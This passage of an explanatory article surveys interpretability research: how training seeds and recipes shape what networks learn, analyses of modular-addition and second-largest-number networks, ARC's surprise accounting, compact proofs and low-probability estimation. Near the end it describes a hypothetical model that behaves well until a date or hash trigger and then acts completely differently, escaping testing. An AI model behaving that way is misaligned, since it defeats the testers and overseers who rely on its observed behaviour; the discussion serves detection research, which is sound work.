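Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. At the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If the questions have four options and the models choose each equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models agree on 62.5% of the questions. Some of the disagreement may be guesswork, because these models are small and did no better than chance on four of the eight tasks.

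This study also contains the best evidence that the recipe determines what is learned. van der Wal and colleagues trained probes to detect seven kinds of linguistic information in the models' activations, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic. The probes did about equally well on models trained with different seeds, and the information appeared at about the same stage of training, starting after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 steps. For most tasks, the probes' scores levelled off by about step 10,000. So the recipe seems to determine fairly reliably which linguistic information a model represents, but models that represent the same information may still combine it into different answers.

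Two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden jumps in the loss and worse final scores. Simple statistics of the weights, such as their variance, showed the problem well before the scores fell. Van der Wal and colleagues used these statistics to group each run's checkpoints into five states. The healthy runs moved through the states in order, while the two bad runs returned to earlier ones. These statistics are a crude way to read a network, and they were not much use as an early warning, because predicting the final score reliably took at least 120,000 training steps.

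Small differences between seeds can also come from luck with the test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's test-set error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation over all questions of that kind was only 0.21 points. The runs were nearly equally good, and each happened to do well on different questions. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so some of its runs really were worse than others.

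The seed matters most when the training data fit more than one rule. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to turn statements into questions, for example "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model could learn the English rule, which moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause, or a word-order rule, such as moving whichever auxiliary comes first. The two rules give the same result for every question in the training data but different results for a sentence like "My unicorn that can swim does sing", which the word-order rule turns into "Can my unicorn that swim does sing?"

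Zhao and colleagues trained models from 80 random seeds for each setting and varied the proportion of the other sentences in the data that favoured the English rule or the word-order rule. When 90% favoured the English rule, most of the six-layer models applied it to all the test sentences, but some always used word order. Changing the proportion changed the odds of each outcome. Even when all of these sentences favoured the English rule, some models learned the word-order rule. Small networks trained on modular addition can also learn different algorithms.

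A larger model is not necessarily more predictable. Most of Zhao and colleagues' three-layer models scored around 70%, which suggests they applied neither rule consistently. The six-layer models were more consistent individually but differed more from seed to seed. This variation is easy to miss with only a few runs. If one seed in ten learns the word-order rule, three runs will all learn the same rule about 73% of the time ($0.9^3 + 0.1^3$), and a developer who saw them agree might conclude that the recipe always leads to that rule.

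Retraining a large model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 5% of the data, nearly all the runs scored close to zero on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Above 20%, all the runs scored around the 25% expected from guessing, or better. At 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or more. Their training losses formed a single smooth cluster, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the split.

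This split is less striking than the one between grammar rules, because the low-scoring models had only failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. A 1.5-billion-parameter version learned the format with every seed at the same 10%. A bigger model or more relevant data removed the effect of the seed here, so a developer could have solved the problem by changing the recipe.

### Networks that predict orbits

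Networks trained with different recipes can also make equally good predictions in different ways. Flint presumed that a network trained on planetary positions would learn Newton's laws. Two groups of researchers have trained real networks on orbits and got opposite results.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, and cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that the network could treat positions like words. The trained network had 109 million parameters and predicted the next position almost perfectly in systems it had not seen before, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

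Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned this network to output the gravitational force on a planet. If it had been computing something like that force all along, it should have needed only a few examples. They gave it the correct force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a simple formula to fit some numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. Newton's law is

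$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. For five samples of solar systems, the program returned five different formulas, none of which was Newton's. One of them made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all.

The network had no way to learn a planet's mass from its orbit, which may make this test look unfair. A planet's mass cancels out of its own acceleration, and the simulations ignored the planets' pull on one another. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which removes the mass. In the larger test, they gave the network two correct force values from each test system. The strange formulas should still be read with some caution, since symbolic regression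 can return almost anything when it is fitting bad numbers. They are better evidence that the network had not learned a single law than that it was computing the cosine of a cosine.

The same team found a likely reason in networks trained on the board game Othello, which predict the next move from the moves so far. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. Training had rewarded only predicting the next move, which doesn't require telling such boards apart. Vafa and colleagues found this tendency to confuse boards that allow the same moves in all five architectures they tried. So here the objective gave quite different networks something in common, though not a full understanding of the board.

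Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, did recover Newton's law, from 30 years of NASA data on the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They used a graph network, which applies one small neural network to every pair of bodies. It took in the displacement between two bodies and an adjustable number for each, and produced an interaction $\vec{F}_{ij}$. The acceleration of body $i$ was then

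$$\vec{a}_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j \neq i} \vec{F}_{ij}, \qquad \vec{F}_{ij} = -\vec{F}_{ji}$$

where $m_i$ is the adjustable number for that body. These equations are Newton's second and third laws, so training only had to find the interaction and the masses. Symbolic regression on the interaction then picked out the correct law from over a hundred million candidate formulas. The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average, which fell to 1.6% when the researchers put the formula in place of the small network and fitted the masses again.

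The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions began to drift after several months. It was a simplified description of what the network did, without the network's errors. Even with the built-in physics, the result still depended partly on chance. Lemos and colleagues used ten random seeds and restarted any run that got stuck at a high loss.

The transformer was trained only to predict positions, and nothing in its architecture corresponded to a force. Lemos and colleagues designed part of their network to represent the force, so they also knew where to look for it afterwards. But the two studies differ in so many other ways, including the data and the quantity the network predicts, that comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

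Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the transformer's recipe more systematically, beginning with the 7,000 bins. The network starts with an unrelated random list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from the data which bins are next to each other. In Vafa and colleagues' network, a probe could recover the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. It is hard to see how a network could compute a distance-dependent force from such a poor map. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off, but adding noise to the positions during training largely fixed this.

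With accurate positions, what the network learned depended on its context length, the number of past positions it could use. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} + \vec{a}_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

A network that has the last two positions lacks only the acceleration $\vec{a}_t$, which gravity determines. A network with a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve, as Kepler did before Newton explained why orbits are ellipses. Liu and colleagues trained probes for both kinds of quantity:

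| Past positions available | $R^2$ of the probe for force | $R^2$ of the probe for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

These results fit the idea that one setting in the recipe determines whether a network learns Newton's method or Kepler's, but they don't prove it. An $R^2$ of 0.9 is still high, so each network also contained a good deal of information about the other method's quantities. The sun had the same mass in every simulation, so the force depends only on the planet's position, and a network could represent the force as a by-product of representing that position. Intervening on the network's supposed representation of the force would give stronger evidence than these probes.

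The networks with a longer context also made more accurate predictions, so a developer who chose a context length by test score would end up with a network that had learned ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with situations unlike its training data. That seems plausible for, say, a planet with a second star pulling on it, whose orbit would no longer be an ellipse. Their result is encouraging for people who want to control what a network learns through its training recipe, since changing an ordinary setting was enough. But they already knew Newton's law, so they tried a context length of two because his equation needs only two positions, and they could train a probe for force.

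## Small networks that have been taken apart

When a network is small enough, researchers can try to work out its whole computation from the weights, without knowing in advance what to look for. The best-known example is a network that learned to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock.

### Adding by rotation

Modular addition means adding two numbers and starting again from zero whenever the total reaches a fixed limit. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this with a limit of 113, which gives 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They trained it on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. It started getting nearly all of those right only after about 10,000 passes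 through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

When Nanda and colleagues looked inside the trained network, they saw that its internal values rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. This led them to the following algorithm. The network represents each number $a$ as a point on a circle, with coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. The angle per unit is $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, so counting up to 113 completes $k$ full turns and ends where it began. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The network has only the coordinates to work with, but two trigonometric identities give the coordinates of the sum:

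$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, the network gives each possible answer $c$ a score, using a third identity:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

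On a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, each hour is 30 degrees, and 10 + 3 works out like this:

| Step | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Place 10 at 300 degrees | cosine 0.5, sine −0.87 |
| Place 3 at 90 degrees | cosine 0, sine 1 |
| Cosine of the sum | 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 |
| Sine of the sum | (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Score for answer 1 (cosine 0.87, sine 0.5) | 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1 |
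| Score for answer 2 (cosine 0.5, sine 0.87) | 0.87 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.87 = 0.87 |
| Score for answer 7 (cosine −0.87, sine −0.5) | −0.87 × 0.87 − 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ −1 |

With 113 numbers on the circle, the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, so a little noise could make it win. The network avoids this by using five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adding up the scores. Only the correct answer scores 1 on all five. For example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the first circle, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of the 113 steps in a full turn, but it scores −0.99 on the second.

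Nanda and colleagues found most of these formulas by inspecting weights and activations, then checked them by intervening on the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the main layer, a simple formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation. They replaced these neurons' values with those given by the formulas. They also removed some components that the algorithm needs and some that it doesn't. Before any of these changes, the network had a loss of 0.00000024.

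| Intervention | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons' values with the formulas' values | Rises by 3% |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the final scores | Falls by 70% |
| Keep only the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the sum | Falls by 50% |
| Remove those ten directions | Rises to 5.27 |

A network that gave every answer the same probability would have a loss of 4.73, so removing the ten directions made this network worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies also raised the loss a lot. The two removals that lowered the loss are perhaps more convincing evidence. If the algorithm were only a rough description of something more complicated, we would expect the network to do worse without the parts that the description leaves out.

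The same knowledge helped to explain the delayed jump. Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier stages of training, removed the five frequencies from the network's scores, and measured the loss on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes or so, the network memorised answers and didn't rely on these frequencies. Between then and about pass 9,400, removing them raised the training loss more and more, although the loss on the test pairs stayed flat. The network was therefore forming its algorithm thousands of passes before its test results improved. They improved once weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had begun to remove the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues couldn't have used this method to forecast the jump, because they had to analyse the finished network to learn which frequencies to remove, and they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

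### A second way to add

Networks built and trained in almost the same way can learn different methods of addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer on modular addition with a limit of 59. The standard transformer used the rotation algorithm, which they call the Clock. In the other, they fixed the attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much weight each item of the input gets, so that both numbers always got equal weight. The Clock has to multiply values that depend on the two inputs, and attention is good at this. With its attention fixed, the network learned a different method, which they call the Pizza.

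The Pizza starts with the same circle but takes the average of the two points, which lies inside it:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Here $E_a$ is the point for $a$. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15 degrees. 6 and 7 also add up to 1, and their midpoint is (−0.93, −0.25), in the opposite direction at 195 degrees. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network only has to find which line a midpoint is closest to, which is the same as finding which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. This takes absolute values instead of multiplication, and ReLU neurons can compute absolute values easily.

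This method has a weakness that the Clock doesn't have. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still have midpoints close to the centre and therefore produce weak scores. The network compensates by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network's accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three.

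The weakness also let Zhong and colleagues tell the two algorithms apart. In the Pizza, the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the two inputs, because of the factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$. When they isolated individual circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

They then trained many networks with intermediate amounts of attention. Below a certain amount, the networks mostly learned the Pizza, and above it they mostly learned the Clock. Wider networks needed more attention before the Clock became more common. All the networks in this comparison had perfect test accuracy, so the test couldn't show which algorithm a network had learned. A developer who wanted the Clock could get it fairly reliably by changing this one setting, but only because someone had taken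 apart networks of both kinds and knew what the setting did.

The two algorithms don't cover everything that such networks learn. By a fairly strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, and the share was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues did not analyze these in detail, leaving that for later.

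Whether the Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a more abstract algorithm that both would be versions of. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the trigonometric identities in a quite different network, an image generator that adds numbers given as pictures.

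### Putting a number on an explanation

Nanda and colleagues' explanation is one of the most complete for any trained network, but it isn't exact. It accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and 79 neurons don't fit the simple formulas closely. The interventions suggest that these unexplained parts matter little. ARC wants more from an explanation, and treats explaining a network as producing a mechanistic estimate.

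A mechanistic estimate predicts a network's average behaviour, such as its accuracy, from its structure rather than from sample runs. It can be very crude. For example, if a network has to choose between ten positions, we might estimate its accuracy at 10% before examining anything else. ARC mostly grades these estimates by comparing their error with the error of random sampling that uses the same amount of compute. It uses surprise accounting to decide whether an explanation is complete.

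Surprise accounting measures in bits how much luck is left in a result once someone has explained it. A coin that lands heads gives one bit of surprise, and ten heads in a row give ten. In general, an event with probability $p$ gives $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. An explanation can reduce the surprise of a result, but it may itself depend on things that just happened to work out, so these count too:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

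ARC's 2024 *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies this to a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true three quarters of the time on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
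| In addition, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| In addition, each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Together, the patterns in the last row mean that the bottom half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be true, so the final OR gate must be true as well. The third row took 15 more bits than the second and saved almost nothing, and it became useful only together with the last pattern. Someone who had stopped at the third row might have concluded that the NOT gates were irrelevant.

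The counts depend on what else we assume could have happened. Noticing the OR gate adds one bit to the total only if we assume that the gate had to be either an AND or an OR. Nobody has found a principled way to choose these alternatives, so the totals are best read as approximate.

ARC compares the length of an explanation of a trained network, in bits, with the number of bits of selection in training. An explanation that is much longer than that leaves as a coincidence something that presumably has a reason. If a network has only memorised facts, a list of those facts can still be a full explanation, because no shorter one exists.

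### Ten parameters

ARC published AlgZoo in January 2026, during a dispute about how ambitious interpretability research should be, to show how hard this standard is to meet. The collection has four families of networks, each for a different simple task. ARC has spent by far the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a set of hidden neurons after each. If $x_t$ is the next number and $h_t$ contains the current values of the hidden neurons, the update and the final scores are

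$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t), \qquad \text{scores} = W^{oh}h_n$$

The three $W$s are tables of weights, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. A network with $d$ hidden neurons and lists of length $n$ has $d + d^2 + nd$ weights. That is 10 weights for two neurons and two numbers, 32 for four neurons and three numbers, and 432 for sixteen neurons and ten numbers.

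In a list of two, the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. ARC's analysis of the trained network with 10 parameters led to a hand-built version in which every weight is +1 or −1. If its two neurons contain $p$ and $q$ and the next number is $x$, their new values are

$$p' = \mathrm{ReLU}(q - p + x), \qquad q' = \mathrm{ReLU}(p - q - x)$$

After the last number, the first position scores $p - q$ and the second $q - p$.

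On the input (3, 1), it works as follows:

1. Both hidden neurons start at 0. The network reads 3, which adds 3 to the first neuron and −3 to the second. ReLU turns the −3 into 0, so the neurons now have the values (3, 0).
2. The weights between the neurons turn (3, 0) into (−3, 3). The network reads 1, which adds (1, −1) and gives (−2, 2). After ReLU the neurons have the values (0, 2).
3. The first position scores 0 − 2 = −2 and the second −0 + 2 = 2. The network picks the second position, which contains the 1.

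We can also show algebraically that this network is right for every possible pair of numbers. After the first number, the two neurons hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)$, and the first minus the second is always $x_0$. Before ReLU in the second step, the neurons therefore hold $x_1 - x_0$ and $x_0 - x_1$. Taking differences in the same way at the output gives the first position a score of $x_1 - x_0$ and the second a score of $x_0 - x_1$, so the first position scores higher exactly when the first number is smaller.

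The trained network has the same pattern of plus and minus signs, but its weights are less tidy, and it is wrong about once in 13,000 pairs. ARC also explained this error rate. The difference between the network's two scores (second minus first) has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, with positive coefficients that change between regions of the plane of possible inputs. This difference should always have the same sign as $x_0 - x_1$. Six regions need checking. In four, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. The mismatch leaves a sliver of inputs that the network gets wrong, roughly one in $2\pi \times 2{,}048$, or about 13,000.

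| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 weights between the neurons is larger or smaller than 1 | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in 4 regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to one part in 2,048 in 2 regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The calculation was practically exact, so it leaves nothing unexplained. Forty bits also seems a reasonable amount of selection for training to have applied, since training probably had to make those two pairs of coefficients nearly equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. The estimate also took only a handful of operations, whereas testing would have needed tens of thousands of examples to reach the same precision.

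This analysis consisted mostly of checking the regions one by one, and ARC would not accept that as an explanation of a larger network. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the list of checks would soon contain far more bits than the weights and take longer to compute than testing the network.

### Thirty-two parameters

The next network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Going through all its regions was no longer good enough, so ARC looked for approximate symmetries, where one part of the network does nearly the same as another and a single check can cover both. Using different symmetries, the researchers got two estimates of the network's accuracy, which took different amounts of computation. Both were roughly as efficient as testing the network on random samples, whereas the estimate for the smallest network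 was far more efficient than sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network but is less sure than with the first.

The analysis again allowed ARC to build a better network by hand, this time with 99.99% accuracy. This is good evidence that the researchers understood how such a network can do the task, but weaker evidence that they understood the trained one, because a hand-built network can leave out whatever they didn't understand. Those missing parts may be what cause the trained network's mistakes.

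### Where the analysis stalls

The 432-parameter network shows this difference clearly. It has sixteen neurons, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3% of the time. There are too many regions to check, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable function.

It began with two neurons, which it numbers 2 and 4, that receive almost no input from the rest. If $x$ is the number that the network has just read, their new values are approximately

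$$n_2' = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4), \qquad n_4' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - n_2 - n_4)$$

Neuron 7 takes the same two values and does the reverse subtraction, $n_7' = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4 - x)$. If the list begins with 2, 5, 3 and 7, the three neurons go through these values:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

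Neuron 2 always contains the largest number before the latest one, or zero if all the numbers so far are negative. Neuron 4 shows how far the latest number is above that maximum, and neuron 7 shows how far it is below. Neuron 6 is like neuron 7 but ignores the second-to-last number, and neuron 1 ignores the third-to-last.

The pattern behind these neurons is a set of maximums that each leave out one number. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten maximums and is 99% accurate. But it needs 22 hidden neurons, six more than the trained network, so the trained network must be using a method that takes fewer neurons, at least in part.

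ARC understands five of the neurons but is stuck on the other eleven, for three reasons. First, the five were easy because most of their incoming weights are close to zero, while most of the other eleven have strong connections to many neurons, so the researchers can't isolate a small group to study. Second, they haven't been able to match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network. Third, their formulas for the five neurons are approximate, and they don't track the errors, which get larger for neurons that build on other neurons.

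The last reason may matter because the network is wrong about 4.7% of the time, and small errors could well decide the close cases. ARC expects that a good estimate would have to combine the study of individual neurons with the symmetry methods from the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to do most of the analysis. Even though the network would fit on a single page, ARC would consider an estimate that does as well as random sampling a major breakthrough.

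ARC has invited others to try. An estimate for one network might be close by luck, so the challenge is to match sampling on average over many slightly altered copies of the network. Two people soon posted partial answers. *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model*, a comment under ARC's post, describes four neurons with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest so far, and the time since the largest appeared. The formula fits these neurons' activity well, with an $R^2$ of 0.992, or around 0.95 for some subsets of inputs. The commenter said they only partly understood how the weights produce this behaviour, and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

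Martin Keane studied the network as a whole. When he set all the numbers except the two largest to zero, the network got every answer right, which suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the smaller numbers. Switching off almost any neuron badly reduced its accuracy, whereas removing the unexplained parts of the modular-addition network helped. Keane found that the hidden neurons' activations move along a spiral as the network reads the list, and that the output weights convert the position on the spiral into a position in the list. A small shift distinguishes lists where the largest number comes before the second largest from lists where it comes after.

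In the same discussion, someone asked Keane to turn this into a mechanistic estimate, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them in runs. He replied with a partial method. Once you know which neurons ReLU sets to zero at each step, the rest of the computation is ordinary multiplication and addition, so all the steps combine into a single table of weights. Each pair of positions of the two largest numbers has its own table. Keane wasn't sure he had done what was asked, and as of August 2026 the discussion contained no estimate of the network's accuracy that met the challenge.

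### Proofs as a test of understanding

Surprise accounting is hard to apply to half-finished explanations like these. Another way to grade an explanation is by how much it helps prove something about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 transformers with different random seeds, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

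The networks all work in roughly the same way, so here the training recipe did determine the algorithm. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number one smaller, so 20 gets about 41 times as much as 17. It then copies whatever it attends to into its output. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value. Running the network on all 16.8 million possible lists would prove its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but that proof is very long. Understanding the network makes shorter proofs possible. One shortcut uses the fact that the output depends on an average weighted by attention, so it is enough to check lists with at most three different numbers. If the network is right when each of the smaller numbers appears without the others,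 it is also right when they appear together. However, the proof has to allow for the worst case wherever the network hasn't been checked.

| Proof | Computer operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with up to three different numbers | about $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Use the whole explanation of attention and copying | about $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
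| The same, with a cruder way of combining the errors | about $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is another sixteen times shorter and loses a lot more. Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof and found that the shorter ones generally required more understanding of the network. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. The guarantee can therefore be used to measure how accurate an explanation is, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading explanations that researchers have found by other methods. Compact proofs are less useful for finding new explanations, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that theirs led to no really new insight about the networks.

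The main obstacle is again that small errors accumulate. Suppose ten parts of a network can each shift a score by 1 in either direction, for reasons nobody understands. If the shifts are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 3. A proof has to allow for 10, unless someone can prove that the shifts don't all go in the same direction. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the weight tables behind the attention separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. Their network had only one layer, and in a deeper network the errors could grow at every layer.

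ARC funded this work and concluded from it that proofs are too strict a standard for large networks. It points out that mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, because nobody has noticed any pattern that would make the digits uneven, but they can't prove it. ARC wants to reason about networks the same way, by assuming that errors are unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. It tried this on one of the transformers that pick the largest number, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were. But unlike a proof, such an estimate can be wrong, since there may be a connection that nobody has found.

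## Predicting behaviour from the weights without sampling

ARC wants estimates that don't depend on test runs because some failures are too rare to show up in tests. A developer who runs a model a billion times has only about a one in ten chance of seeing a failure that happens once in ten billion runs. In *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton of ARC argues that such failures still matter because they can become far more common on inputs unlike those in the tests.

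Hilton's example is a model that works out the current year from whatever it reads. It behaves well as long as the year is before 2032, and then does something completely different. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president. As with the factors of RSA-2048 in Filan's example, the trigger could also be something that the testers can't produce, such as an input whose hash begins with a long run of zeros. (A hash function turns any input into a string of digits and is practically impossible to reverse.)

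Hilton hopes that developers won't need one. They could fill the articles with random names and details, so that a few might convince the model, and then work out from the model's structure how often the trigger would fire.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple case where knowing the structure helps. Suppose a detector calls an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, they all hold with probability

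$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

Finding this by brute force takes about $10^{18}$ runs, or about 32,000 years at a million runs per second. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each from about a million runs and multiply the results, which takes about three million runs, or three seconds.

The saving depends on the conditions being independent. If some connection between them raised the true probability to $10^{-10}$, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 100 million, and three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the mistake. The explanation therefore has to be right about how the three conditions relate, as well as what they are.

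### The matching sampling principle

ARC requires only that an algorithm can use these explanations, so they can be as long as the network and just as hard for people to read. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that an algorithm given a suitable explanation can predict a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would with the same amount of computation.

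In symbols, let $M_\theta(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on a random input $x$. ARC's first version of the principle states that for every architecture $M$ there is an estimation algorithm $\mathbb{G}_M$, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation $\pi$ of length $|\pi| \le O(|\theta|)$, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$:

$$\text{running time of } \mathbb{G}_M \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\text{Time}(M_\theta)\right)$$

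$$\left(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta, \pi, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\right)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\, \text{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$$

and $\mathbb{G}_M$ is mechanistic. Here $O(\ldots)$ means "at most a fixed multiple of", and $\text{Time}(M_\theta)$ is the cost of running the network once. The two formulas describe what sampling achieves with $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the algorithm may use about as much computation as 10,000 runs, and its error may be at most 1% of the standard deviation of the network's outputs.

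ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic algorithm never assumes that unexamined inputs behave like the ones it has examined. Suppose a crude argument gives 0 as a network's average output, and the algorithm then tries 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic algorithm has to answer $100/2^n$, which is practically zero, because it has no explanation that covers the other inputs. If the network does output 1 for every input, ARC expects that there is a short explanation, which the algorithm needs to get the right answer.

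This gap in the definition matters because ordinary sampling already meets the other two conditions, at least on average, so the conjecture would be almost trivial without the word "mechanistic". Hilton says ARC's researchers can usually tell with some confidence whether an algorithm qualifies, but he accepts that they can't yet state the rule in a way others can check.

The first version has another problem, which ARC has fixed. The explanation could simply contain the network's average output, and the algorithm could copy it. ARC therefore splits the input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. The algorithm has to estimate the average over $x$ for a randomly chosen $c$, using an explanation that doesn't depend on $c$:

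$$\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\left(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\right]$$

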